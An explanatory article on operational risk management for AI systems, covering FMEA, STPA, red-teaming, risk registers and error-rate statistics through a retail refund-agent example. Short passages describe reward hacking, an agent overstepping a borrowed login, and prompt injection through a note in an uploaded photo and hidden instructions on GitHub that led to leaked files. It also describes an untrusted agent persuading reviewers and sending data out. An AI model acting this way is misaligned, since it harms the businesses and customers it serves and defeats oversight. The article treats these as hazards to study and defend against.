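# Operational Risk Management for AI Systems: Training Data, Model Architecture and Deployment

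## What operational risk means for an AI system, and who manages it

Operational risk management for an AI system means finding the ways it can fail or cause harm, estimating how likely and serious each one is, putting protections in place and checking that they work. The field takes most of its vocabulary from safety engineering and bank regulation. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety arguments for advanced AI, describes the fairly settled order of steps that safety engineers follow. They identify hazards, assess and control the risk from each, monitor it, set the level of risk they will accept and record all of this. They use those records to argue that the system is safe enough to use.

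### The basic terms

A kettle that has just boiled stands near the edge of a kitchen counter with its cord hanging down. This is a hazard, a state that can lead to harm under some conditions, because somebody could pull the kettle over. The harm would be an actual injury, in this case a scald. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026), which takes its definitions from ISO 12100, the international standard on machine safety, puts a step between hazard and harm. The kettle is only a hazard while the house is empty. A hazardous situation begins when a person comes within reach, for example when a toddler walks into the kitchen.

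Risk combines how likely a harm is, such as a toddler being scalded by a kettle, with how severe it would be. A safeguard is anything that reduces either one. Pushing the kettle to the back of the counter makes a scald less likely, and a locking lid makes it less severe. The risk that remains once the safeguards are in place is called residual risk. In this example, it includes the chance that the toddler drags a chair to the counter and reaches the kettle.

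The same terms apply to software. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) gives the example of a language model, where the hazard is biased answers that harm some groups and benefit others. Khlaaf describes the risk with two ratings. The severity is "critical", because the output could contribute to injuries to several people or to serious errors affecting many, and the likelihood is "occasional", a probability between one in a thousand and one in ten.

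Khlaaf also distinguishes a safe system from one that does what its makers intended, a distinction AI developers often blur. A self-driving car that moves into the correct lane before a turn has met a system requirement. A safety requirement adds that the car must not cross a lane boundary if that would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to brake, speed up or corner at more than two metres per second squared. A car could meet the first requirement and still run a cyclist off the road. Khlaaf argues that well-meant specifications still produce harms nobody foresaw, so somebody has to look for them. That applies even to alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values, where researchers could say that their intentions already include not hurting anyone.

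### From bank losses to AI failures

The usual definition of operational risk comes from banking. The Basel Committee's *Calculation of RWA for operational risk*, part of the international capital rules for banks, defines it as the risk of loss from "inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems or from external events". The definition includes legal risk but excludes strategic and reputational risk. It therefore covers a loss caused by a clerk typing an extra zero, but not one caused by a deliberate decision to lend to a dying industry. The Basel table of loss events already covered models before chatbots became a concern. It lists "model errors" among product flaws and "model / system misoperation" alongside data-entry errors and missed deadlines.

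For an AI system, operational risk is the chance of harm or loss from outside events or from failures in the system, its data, its processes or the people running it. The definition lists data separately because so much of a model's behaviour comes from it. It includes harm as well as loss because a bank's loss record counts the bank's own money, so harm to a customer appears there only when the bank has to pay a fine, a settlement or a repair bill. Safety engineers count a wider range of harms. NASA's *Introduction to System Safety* (2013) includes death, injury, destroyed property, environmental damage and failed missions.

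The banking list of causes carries over well to AI systems, mainly because investigators using it have to look beyond the model. Suppose an AI assistant quotes a customer the wrong overdraft fee. The model may have made up the number. The fee table it read may also have been out of date, nobody may have been responsible for updating the table, or the employee reviewing the assistant's answers may have approved them all without reading them. Each cause needs a different fix, and retraining the model would address only the first.

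The way banks calculate capital for operational risk doesn't transfer well to AI. Under the Basel rules, a bank with a "business indicator" of €35 billion, a measure of size drawn from its accounts, starts from a capital charge of €5.37 billion. The rules compare that figure with fifteen times the bank's average yearly operational losses over the past ten years. The two are equal when losses average about €358 million a year. Unless its national supervisor has switched the comparison off, the bank must hold more capital if its losses are above that level and may hold less if they are below it. This method depends on a decade of good loss records from a business that stays roughly the same. AI developers replace their models within months, and what the last model did wrong is only a loose guide to what the next one will do.

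A deeper difference between conventional software and a language model is where the behaviour comes from. A programmer can point to the line of code that sets an overdraft fee, but nobody wrote a corresponding line in a language model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by an international group of experts, explains that the model learned from examples instead. An inspector therefore has no complete specification to check the model against. *AI Hazard Management* (2023) identifies this as one of the main obstacles to assessing AI risk, because a system that derives its behaviour implicitly from large amounts of data is hard to evaluate directly in operation.

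Engineers who assess machinery often use failure modes and effects analysis, which lists how each part of a machine can break and what follows. The procedure suits parts that fail at random and at measured rates, such as an electronic component that radiation damages. Software, however, fails systematically, because a design flaw is present in every copy and causes trouble whenever the right conditions arise. Only changing the design can fix it. Khlaaf therefore advises AI teams to start from methods that cover the behaviour of a whole system, and recommends the US military's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E.

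Language models do have failure rates that can be measured. The same prompt can produce different answers, so a tester can run it a thousand times and count the bad ones. Much of AI testing consists of such counts, which are useful but apply only to the prompts and model version tested. A chatbot's error rate can change when customers start phrasing their questions differently, whereas a bearing's wear rate stays fairly stable from one machine to the next under similar loads.

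General-purpose models pose a further problem because they have no defined use. Makers of self-driving cars specify an operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather and speeds the car is built for. Khlaaf found no such boundary for general-purpose models and concluded that assessing their risk across every possible use was intractable. An organisation that deploys a model can still set a boundary for its own use. A bank that uses a model only to summarise call notes has a small, checkable domain, even if the underlying model can do many other things, including writing malware.

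### How a language model is made, used and withdrawn

Operational failures can arise at any point in a model's life, and how the model is built explains many of them. Developers and data workers first collect text from across the internet, remove duplicates and filter out harmful material. In pretraining, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples through a neural network, which is made of many simple, connected calculating units. An algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights, each time the network predicts badly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model with broad knowledge but no specific task. A typical failure in these stages is a filter that misses material it should have removed. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), a philosophy paper,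 attributes both hate speech and bomb-making instructions from language models to the properties of the text they were trained on.

Fine-tuning trains the base model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as a collection of X-ray images. Teams often make the mistake of checking only the skill they wanted to improve. A model can get better at reading X-rays and also stop refusing dangerous requests.

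Reinforcement learning follows fine-tuning or alternates with it. The model attempts tasks, and the training program adjusts it according to a score called the reward, which may reflect human preferences or an automatic check, such as whether code runs. The characteristic failure is reward hacking, in which the model earns the reward in a way the designers did not intend. In 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described an early case in which a program playing a boat-racing game learned to circle a lagoon, hitting the same targets for points, and never finished the race.

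Developers test a model between rounds of training. A model may pass on the test prompts but fail when a user rewords them, or the test may omit the situation that later causes a failure. Developers then combine the model with other components to make a system that people can use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, the system built around it, which adds a chat window, web access and content filters. Some components let a model use tools and take actions over many steps, which makes it an agent.

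A developer's staff often use a model before it is released to the public, and sometimes it is never released. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that outsiders know little about this internal use. The likely failure here involves permissions. For example, an engineer might lend an agent a personal login to save time, and the agent might then change or delete something that its task didn't require it to touch.

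Public release exposes an AI system to users its testers did not anticipate. In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, issued a framework to help its examiners judge banks' use of AI. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* reports that the OCC singled out false statements about fees, interest rates and account status as a source of customer harm and legal liability. The OCC also warned that an AI system can work normally in technical terms while causing harm. Monitoring only for crashes and slow responses will miss such harm. Updates after release also carry risk, because a supplier may add an AI feature to a product a bank already uses without the bank noticing the change.

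Retirement gets the least attention of any stage of an AI system's life. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide to security controls, divides that life into design, development, deployment and operation, and covers decommissioning under both design and operation. The team designing a system should know how it will shut the system down. Otherwise the team may switch off the model but leave its passwords active and its stored conversations unprotected, or discover afterwards that a customer's product still depended on the model.

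### Where the field came from

Systematic safety engineering mostly dates from after the Second World War. NASA traces it to industries that had to win over a sceptical public. Nuclear power was the subject of a national debate, and airlines were trying to persuade people to fly. Chemical companies were building larger plants that held deadlier substances. The US Air Force took up safety engineering after a series of missile silo accidents, and its early requirements led in 1969 to the first version of the military standard that Khlaaf now recommends for AI.

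Nuclear engineers also learned to quantify the risk of accidents that had never happened. The Atomic Energy Commission, which promoted nuclear power, wanted to convince the public that reactor accidents were very unlikely. But according to the NRC, today's US nuclear regulator, engineers had neither the data nor an accepted method to prove this until the late 1960s. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 provided a method, probabilistic risk assessment. After fierce criticism, the regulator disavowed the study's executive summary, and the study regained its standing only after a major reactor accident. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, face a similar credibility problem because they estimate the risks of products they sell.

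Banks came to the subject through credit scores and trading models. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued joint guidance on model risk (SR 11-7 in the Federal Reserve's numbering). For fifteen years it was the standard reference for checking models at US banks. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it on April 17, 2026, and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew that agency's version the same day. The new guidance defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences associated with models, including those that follow from using a sound model for the wrong purpose. It is not binding, and the agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

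A footnote in the revised guidance excludes generative AI, which includes language models, and agentic AI because both are new and changing quickly. The guidance therefore covers a statistical model that scores loan applications but not a chatbot that discusses the loan with the applicant. The agencies still expect banks to govern the excluded tools through their general risk management. The OCC's November framework partly fills the gap. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026), a law firm's analysis, calls it the first AI-specific framework from a federal bank regulator. The framework creates no new duties and no separate category of AI risk. Examiners are to treat an AI failure as a new cause of risks that banks already manage, including operational risk. This is close to the approach the Basel definition suggests.

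"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, did the most within AI research to turn general worry into engineering problems. It defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design, and proposed research on five problems, including reward hacking and systems that meet conditions unlike those of their training. In 2023 Anthropic and then OpenAI published the first safety frameworks, which are company policies on how a developer assesses and limits severe risks.

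### Who does the work

Several kinds of specialists manage these risks, and they are easiest to tell apart by what they produce. A safety engineer produces a hazard analysis and the requirements that follow from it, such as the rule about lane boundaries. For a high-stakes system, the engineer may also write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Evaluators build tests and report the scores and the test conditions. Red-teamers try to make the system fail, and their useful output is an attack that a colleague can reproduce.

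Model risk managers work mostly in banks. They keep an inventory of the models in use and validate each one, normally before its first use. The Federal Reserve's guidance divides validation into three tasks: examining the design and its assumptions, comparing the model's outputs with what happened, and monitoring the model as conditions change. Internal auditors then check whether the validation is rigorous, without repeating it.

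Khlaaf distinguishes safety, which protects the world from the system, from security, which protects the system from the world. Security staff therefore control who can reach the model's weights, keep records of where data came from, verify that nobody has altered a model file, and preserve the logs. In practice, the two fields overlap. RAND lists red-teaming and safety testing among its security controls in all four phases, so either department could be responsible for them. Incident responders rely on the logs when something goes wrong. They suspend an agent or cut its permissions, restore a working service, and afterwards record what happened and why.

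Employees who approve an AI system's actions one at a time, or watch it run and step in, also manage its operational risk, though few would call themselves risk managers. Many safeguards depend on them. The OCC expects such a reviewer to have the expertise, information, authority and time to reject what the system proposes, so just clicking a button is not enough.

No single qualification leads to these jobs, and the existing exams come from related occupations. The International Association of Privacy Professionals certifies people in AI governance, and ISACA, an association of information-technology auditors, offers a credential in AI audit to people who already hold an audit qualification. Passing these multiple-choice exams is better evidence that someone knows the rules and controls than that they can break or measure a model. Certificates for whole companies are even less related to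 the daily work, because a company can have an orderly management process without anyone having properly examined its model. Khlaaf notes that people often confuse standards for managing an organisation's risks, such as ISO/IEC 42001, with the assessment of a particular system.

A profession also needs some agreement about what its members do, and the field has not settled this. Khlaaf found AI researchers using "hazard", "risk" and "threat" interchangeably. *What Is AI Safety?* rejects the idea that the field is a branch of engineering. It argues that central work, from theories of why an AI agent might seek power to proposals for licensing large models, uses no engineering methods, and that the field's members are united by the aim of preventing harm from AI. That is persuasive as a description of a research field, but the narrower engineering view works better for hiring or certifying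 people because it names skills that an examiner can test.

Without a common credential, the most practical standard is one that bank supervisors use, which the Federal Reserve calls "effective challenge". It means critical review by people who have the expertise to understand the model, enough independence to be objective and enough standing in the organisation to get it changed. Even a highly skilled tester lacks independence if their bonus depends on the launch date, and lacks standing if nobody has to answer their reports.

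## Finding the hazards and recording them

Suppose a retailer gives its customer-service chat to an AI agent that handles 10,000 requests a day. The agent reads a customer's message, looks up the order, checks the refund policy and can pay out up to $200 without approval. Larger claims go to staff. Before launch, someone has to work out how this arrangement could cost the company money or hurt its customers, and record those hazards in a form that colleagues will still use a year later.

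Safety engineers use two structured methods to find hazards. In failure mode and effects analysis, they go through a process step by step. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis, they examine who controls what, and based on what information. Software teams also use red-teaming to find problems that nobody has listed.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

Military engineers were using failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) in the 1940s. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues describe the steps in *Beyond the ML Model* (2023). The analyst lists everything the process has to do, asks how each step could go wrong (the failure mode), and records the effect, the cause and any check that might catch it. Each failure mode then gets three scores from 1 to 10: how severe the effect is, how likely the cause is to occur and how likely the checks are to miss the failure. The team multiplies the scores to get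 a risk priority number and deals first with the failure modes that have the highest numbers.

When the refund agent looks up an order, it might open the wrong one because two customers share a name, and read out a stranger's address. A team might score that failure 7 for severity, 4 for occurrence and 6 for detection, which multiply to 168. When the agent writes its reply, the reply might be curt. Scores of 3, 8 and 7 for that failure also multiply to 168. The leaked address is more urgent than the curt reply, so a sensible team checks the severity score before the product.

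Rismani and colleagues tried the method on a text-to-image product, which draws pictures from written descriptions. They found 22 failure modes in the six steps that filter the training data, 12 of them with clear social or ethical consequences. In one that had received little public discussion, a filter for removing text in other languages could also remove new English words, or words that only some social groups use. The product might then work badly for artists from those groups.

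FMEA requires an analyst to list a system's parts or steps, but a language model has few that can be usefully separated. For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies who assess the social and ethical risks of machine learning. One research scientist told them that in large models "the boundaries are not there anymore" between functions. In practice, analysts can apply FMEA to the work around the model instead, as in the image study. Even then, FMEA is designed to find failures, so it can miss a loss that occurs when every step goes as planned.

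FMEA is worth the effort when a process has stable steps and the people who run it can describe them. In the image study, one analysis of one stage took 10 to 12 hours, not counting the interviews and workshops that provided the information for it.

### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

In the early 2000s the safety researcher Nancy Leveson proposed a model of accidents in which safety depends both on whether the parts work and on how people, machines and organisations control one another. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which she developed with John Thomas, is a four-stage procedure based on that model.

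The analyst begins with losses, meaning outcomes that the people affected would not accept. The refund agent could cause at least these:

- L1: The retailer pays money it does not owe.
- L2: A customer does not get money that the retailer owes.
- L3: One customer's personal details reach another person.

These hazards can lead to those losses:

- H1: The agent can pay an invalid claim, or pay a valid one twice (L1).
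- H2: A valid claim can stay unpaid without any employee knowing (L2).
- H3: The agent can open orders that do not belong to the customer in the chat (L3).

A hazard can be restated as a design rule that prevents it. For H3, the rule is that the agent must be able to open only the logged-in customer's orders.

The second stage is to draw a diagram of who gives instructions to whom and what information comes back. A customer-service manager sets the refund policy. The agent sends refund orders to the payment system, which returns a confirmation. Supervisors read a sample of the chats that ended in a refund, and the finance team sees the refund total once a month. The diagram already shows a gap, because no information comes back about the customers the agent turned away.

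The lines of control can also change with how a system is used. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, studied a system that warns doctors of possible sepsis in premature babies. Officially, the system only advises, but if the hospital requires doctors to act on every alarm, it in effect controls what they do, and the diagram should show that.

In the third stage the analyst takes each instruction, or control action, and asks when it would be unsafe. The person or program in charge might fail to give it, give it when it does harm, give it at the wrong time or keep it in force for the wrong length of time. The fourth stage looks for causes. For the refund agent, the results might include these:

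| How it goes wrong | Unsafe control action | A possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The agent refuses a refund that the retailer owes and closes the chat (H2) | The policy text predates a longer holiday returns period, and nobody reviews refusals |
| Given when it does harm | The agent refunds a "missing" parcel that did arrive (H1) | The agent has no access to the courier's delivery record and relies on the customer's word |
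| Wrong time | The agent sends a second refund order while the first is still going through (H1) | The payment system takes 40 seconds to confirm, and the agent tries again after 30 |
| Wrong duration | The manager leaves a temporary rule in force after a courier strike, so the agent keeps paying without proof (H1) | The rule has no end date, and ending it is nobody's job |

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon list five parts of a complete unsafe control action: who acts, what the action is, how it goes wrong, under what circumstances, and which hazard follows. The circumstances matter most here because without them the third row would read "the agent sends a refund order", which is what the agent is supposed to do.

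FMEA could easily miss that double payment, because the payment system is slow but within its specification, and software normally retries when it gets no response. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) makes the general point that a loss can follow even when every component in a control loop operates properly. The fix is to give each refund a reference number so that the payment system ignores the repeat.

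Agents with several tools create many hazards of this kind. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that can list and change calendar events and send email. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the reason in its email to colleagues. Each tool worked, but using them together caused the harm.

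Doshi and colleagues adapt STPA to find such combinations, then turn the results into rules that a separate program would check before each tool call. The program would block some sequences, require others, let safe ones through and ask the user about the rest. For the refund agent, it could block any refund to a card that was not used for the order. They have so far tested the idea only on a formal model of an agent system, where an automated search found leaks of private data without the rules but none with them.

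### How well the structured methods work

The image study comes closest to a direct comparison, since Rismani and colleagues applied both methods to the same three stages: preparing the data, combining the model with its filters, and an artist's use of the product. Across the three stages, FMEA produced 47 failure modes and STPA produced 47 unsafe control actions, but their contents differed. STPA also identified failures between teams, such as a responsible-AI team sending its filtering requirements too late for the product team to use them, which no test of the model would reveal. The same researcher led all six analyses, so ideas from one could have carried over into another, and the main check on the results was comparison with published work.

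*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies the method to an AI company that uses an agent of unknown trustworthiness for its own research. The analysis lists six losses and refers to 18 hazards, then traces the loss of the company's intellectual property back to possible technical and human causes. A command to clear the agent's memory may fail, with nothing checking whether it worked. Security staff may notice an attempt to send data out but lack the authority to stop a project that managers want finished. The agent may also persuade a reviewer to approve suspicious work.

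Mylius compared these findings with an existing sketch of a safety case for the same set-up and identified factors that the sketch should address. This was a fairly easy test, because the sketch was not meant to be exhaustive. Mylius worked on paper, without a real deployment, and accepts that another systematic method might have reached similar results.

The best evidence from a working business is a pilot at Google, which Mylius cites. Two engineers worked part-time for five months, applying STPA to the reliability of a service. They found defects, and Google says that discovering them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Useful warnings are easier to recognise after an incident, but the effort was small compared with the harm from even one serious failure.

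In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used STPA and two related methods to analyze a coding agent inside a model of a generic AI company, which they pieced together from public documents. They warn that different analysts using the same sources would plausibly draw different diagrams and find different hazards. A team that has the resources should have two people do the analysis separately and then compare their lists of hazards.

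Language models can help list hazards, and Mylius argues that a method with small, defined steps makes their contribution easier to check. The tools need checking too, and *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes an STPA of such tools that found hazards such as unlogged model calls and reports issued with unresolved validation errors. A model can usefully suggest unsafe control actions, but a person should decide which ones matter.

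STPA is worth the effort when several teams or programs share control over something valuable. Rismani and colleagues advise starting it before FMEA, because changing how the parts of a system interact is often harder than changing one part. Companies may be hard to persuade. The practitioners interviewed in 2022 had only about five minutes' introduction to each method and liked the structure of both, but one product manager called them "so far from where our engineering culture is at". A team with only an afternoon could try the Structured What-If Technique, a guided brainstorm with prompts such as timing and amount. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) includes it among the established methods.

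### Red-teaming for hazards nobody has listed

Both structured methods depend on what the analysts can imagine, and some customers will be more inventive in finding ways to get money they aren't owed. In red-teaming, the retailer recruits testers to think like those customers. It sets up a copy of the system that moves no real money, then gives the testers accounts, a time limit and a broad aim, such as getting a refund they aren't owed. The group should include someone from the fraud desk and someone who had no part in building the agent.

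The testers keep an exact record of what they typed, so that colleagues can repeat each successful attack and see how often it works. Somebody then has to identify the general hazard behind the attack. Suppose a tester uploads a photo of a broken lamp containing a note that says a supervisor has approved the refund, and the agent pays. The hazard is that the agent treats text from customers as if it came from staff, so blocking that particular wording would achieve little. Doshi and colleagues mention a real case of this type on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, where hidden instructions led an agent to read private files and publish their contents.

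Red-teaming gives no reliable measure of the hazards that remain. If testers find nothing in two weeks, the system may be sound or they may have looked in the wrong places. A research manager in the 2022 interviews described having a month to build a set of hostile test prompts, which meant trying to think of every keyword that could cause trouble while knowing that the people doing it had biases. Testers can also easily miss slow harms. A tester who plays a customer for two weeks is unlikely to discover the forgotten strike rule or the honest customers who gave up after a refusal.

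The effort makes the most sense for a system that strangers can reach and have a reason to cheat, regardless of how much the results later count in the decision to release it. For an internal tool that summarises meeting notes, an afternoon of work by a few colleagues may be enough.

### Whether safety belongs to the model

*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) argues that AI developers and policymakers focus too narrowly on the model, when safety is a property of the whole system. Dobbe defines a system as different things acting together towards a common end. For an AI product, these include the model, its software and interface, the people who operate or use it and the organisation around them. Tests of the model mostly show how reliable it is, and a reliable model can still be part of an unsafe system.

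Dobbe directs this criticism at the first *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025. The report concedes that technical assessments often miss hazards because test conditions differ from the real world, but it concentrates on technical remedies. Dobbe also calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron.

The refund agent case supports the central claim, because a better language model would not change the double payment or the strike rule. The STPA studies also support the claim, though Dobbe is an author of one of them and most of the researchers set out to show what the method could do.

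Suppose two retailers have identical payment systems, policies and staff, but different models. One model follows the policy, while the other breaks it when a customer asks for the fifth time, so the second retailer loses more money. That retailer could limit the damage with a rule outside the model, but the supplier could fix the fault once for every business that uses the model. Even if safety is a property of the whole system, fixing the model may still be the cheapest way to improve it.

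Dobbe's view is also hard to apply to models removed from their surroundings. Thieves who copy a model's weights can run it without the company's filters or reviewers, so much depends on what the model can and will do after training. Dobbe could rightly reply that the thieves and the company's security staff belong to a larger system, but an analyst has to draw a boundary somewhere. Carlucci and colleagues draw it at the edge of the company, because including all of society would make the analysis too diffuse to produce usable requirements. They present their methods as an addition to tests of the model.

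The oxymoron claim is too strong for somebody deciding on a single deployment. The retailer needs only its own use of the model to be safe enough, as does the bank that just summarises call notes with one. The retailer should treat a bad result on a model test as a possible reason to stop, but a good result is only part of the case for going ahead.

### The risk register

The findings from all three methods go into the risk register, the maintained list of hazards and what the organisation is doing about each. Ziosi and colleagues say that a register should also document the scope and assumptions behind each risk, the method that identified it and every change over time. Two entries for the refund agent might look like this, with ratings in words until the team has made proper estimates:

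| | R-03: Double refund | R-05: Wrongful refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The agent can pay a valid claim twice (H1) | A valid claim can stay unpaid without any employee knowing (H2) |
| Cause | The agent repeats an order before the payment system confirms the first | The agent applies an old policy and closes the chat |
| Method and version | STPA; version 2, after the team added reference numbers | STPA; version 1 |
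| Scope and assumptions | Chat refunds only; the agent can give away nothing except refunds of up to $200 | Chat refunds only; a customer can ask for a person at any point |
| Owner | Head of payments, who can switch off the refund tool | Customer-service manager, who can change the policy and reopen cases |
| First rating | Likely at busy times; small loss per case | Likely after a policy change; serious for some customers |
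| Safeguards | A reference number for each refund; the payment system rejects repeats | An expiry date on the policy text; supervisors read 50 refusals a week |
| Key control indicator | Share of deliberate repeats that the payment system rejects in tests | Share of deliberately wrong refusals, mixed into the sample, that supervisors catch |
| Residual risk | Two chats about one order may produce two reference numbers | Wrong refusals outside the sample |
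| Review when | The agent gains a tool, or the limit or payment system changes | The policy changes or complaints rise |

The key control indicator is a measurable sign of how well a safeguard works. It should have its own row because many safeguards for advanced AI are new and have little or no track record in real use, as Ziosi and colleagues point out. For example, writing "supervisors read refusals" in a register does not show that supervisors notice the incorrect refusals.

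Copying a published list of AI risks is a quick way to fill a register, but it can miss hazards specific to the team's own system. The retailer's copied register might cover bias, invented facts and weapons advice but omit a payment system that takes 40 seconds to confirm. Ziosi and colleagues name several published lists but repeat a warning from earlier research that such lists can give a misleading sense of completeness. A public list is more useful as a check for gaps after the team has done its own analysis. Databases of past incidents can also help with this check, although many rely on voluntary reports and so favour events that attracted attention over those that were most frequent or most harmful.

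Other registers have good entries that nobody acts on. In the 2022 interviews, a product manager could not say whether researchers or product managers were responsible for checking that test data was representative. Some reviewers had no power to act on what they found. In the public record on frontier developers, Carlucci and colleagues found no named holder for four duties, including incident reporting and the authority to pause or restrict a system. They also found a named role that could widen a deployment but none that could narrow it. The companies may have assigned these duties privately. The retailer avoids this problem by naming, for each entry in its register, an owner who can change or stop the relevant part of the service.

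A register can also be accurate at launch and wrong six months later. Suppose the retailer lets the agent send replacement goods. The engineers test the new tool and it works. The agent can now give away a $900 laptop in one chat, though it still needs a member of staff to refund more than $200. Entry R-03 is still written as if refunds were the only thing the agent could give away, because nobody told the head of payments about the change.

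Rismani, Dobbe and Moon found the same kind of problem across their case studies, which also covered an insulin-dosing system and image generators. Losses can arise when retraining, updates or wider use outpace the existing safeguards. Traditional STPA does not usually cover this cause because it was developed for systems with fixed capabilities. The retailer can guard against it by connecting the register to the agent's permissions, so that engineers cannot switch on a new tool until the owners of the affected entries have reviewed them.

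## Estimating risk and deciding how much to accept

The retailer's risk register lists a double refund as "likely at busy times" with a "small loss per case". Before the refund agent goes live, someone has to turn those words into numbers and compare them with a limit. The simplest estimate multiplies likelihood by severity. If the agent issues 50 double refunds a year and each costs $120, the expected loss is $6,000 a year.

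An expected loss is an average, so 1,000 losses of $120 count the same as one loss of $120,000. A large retailer may not care about the difference, but a small one could survive the many small losses and go bankrupt from the single large one. For rare and severe harms, managers also need to know how likely a year's losses are to exceed what the business can absorb.

### Why coloured matrices mislead

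Many organisations use a risk matrix instead of multiplying likelihood by severity. The matrix is a grid with bands of likelihood along one side and bands of severity along the other, and its cells are coloured from green for low risk to red for high risk. It is quick to fill in, and people who cannot agree on a percentage can often agree on a band.

The problem is that the bands are so wide. Khlaaf's "occasional" band runs from one in a thousand to one in ten. Suppose the retailer treats this as an annual probability and pairs it with a severity band of $10,000 to $1 million. Expected losses in that cell then range from $10 to $100,000 a year, but all of them get the same colour.

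A matrix can also put risks in the wrong order. A hazard with a 9% chance of costing $900,000 has an expected loss of $81,000. Another with an 11% chance of costing $20,000 has an expected loss of $2,200. The second hazard falls just inside the next higher likelihood band, so it may get a higher rating and be discussed sooner.

Even the way a team words its register can change the colours. If it splits a hazard with a 12% chance into three entries of 4% each, all three drop into the lower band, although the agent has not changed.

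It helps to put numbers on the bands of a risk matrix. Ziosi and colleagues note that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI accepts a matrix among other formats, and gives an example with ranges for probability and for damage in euros. The retailer can still show its directors a coloured chart, as long as the register includes the estimates behind it.

### What 3,000 clean tests show

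Suppose the team runs 3,000 realistic refund requests through the agent and finds no wrong refunds. The true rate of wrong refunds could be zero, or it could be too low to show up in 3,000 tests.

If the agent gets a fraction *p* of requests wrong, the chance of *n* clean tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance is 5%. For large *n*, the bound is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 3,000 clean tests, it is about 3/3,000, or 0.1%.

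At 10,000 requests a day, a rate of 0.1% means 10 wrong refunds. If each costs $120, the retailer loses $1,200 a day, or about $438,000 a year. This is the upper limit based on the test results at that level of confidence, and the real loss may be far lower. But a manager who approves the launch on this evidence alone can't rule out a loss that large.

To show that the agent makes at most one wrong refund a day, the team needs an upper bound of 0.01% on the error rate, which takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. One wrong refund in 3,000 tests raises the upper bound to about 0.16%, or 16 wrong refunds a day. If the engineers then fix the fault, they need new requests to test the agent, because it has been fitted to the original 3,000 and a clean result on those would prove little.

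The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use, and teams can easily break this assumption without noticing. If a colleague wrote 30 requests and had a language model reword each one 100 times, the team may effectively have closer to 30 tests, with an upper bound near 10%. If the person or program marking the results overlooks half of the wrong refunds, the bound doubles. Customers also change what they ask for, and dishonest ones will repeat whatever works.

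Wrong refunds may also occur in clusters. An average of 10 a day could mean 10 every day, or none for months followed by thousands in the week after somebody forgets to end a temporary policy. The second pattern would not show up in tests that the team ran before the policy existed.

### Turning a tolerance into thresholds

Besides these figures, the retailer needs a risk tolerance to decide whether the agent is good enough. A risk tolerance is the most risk the retailer will accept, stated as likelihood and severity. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* how to turn a tolerance into rules that engineers can apply. They wrote the framework for frontier developers, but it also works for a refund agent.

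The framework pairs key control indicators, like those in the retailer's register, with key risk indicators, which are measurable signs of how large a risk is. The developer sets paired thresholds for them. If the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach the matching one. If the safeguards cannot meet that threshold, development stops until they can.

Suppose the retailer will tolerate one wrong refund a day, or about $43,800 a year. It adds a separate program that checks each refund order against the courier's records and the customer's purchase before any money moves. The risk indicator is the share of requests on which the agent issues a wrong order, and the control indicator is the share of wrong orders that the program catches. The number of wrong refunds paid is the risk indicator, times the share of wrong orders the program misses, times the 10,000 requests.

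| Requests on which the agent issues a wrong order | Wrong orders a day | Share the program must catch | Planted wrong orders needed to show this, with none missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 90% | About 30 |
| 0.5% | 50 | 98% | About 150 |
| 1% | 100 | 99% | About 300 |

Any two of the agent's error rate, the program's catch rate and the retailer's tolerance determine the third. If the program catches only 80% of wrong orders and the retailer won't change its tolerance, the agent may get no more than 0.05% of requests wrong. If it does worse, the refund tool stays off and staff handle the claims.

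The last column shows why testing the safeguard separately is worthwhile. With 3,000 clean tests of the agent and 30 planted wrong orders, all of which the safeguard caught, the retailer can make nearly the same claim as with 30,000 clean tests. The claim is slightly weaker because either of the two bounds could be wrong. It also fails if the agent and the program share a weakness. For example, if both read the same out-of-date returns policy, the program will approve the orders that the agent gets wrong. The planted orders should therefore copy mistakes the agent is likely to make.

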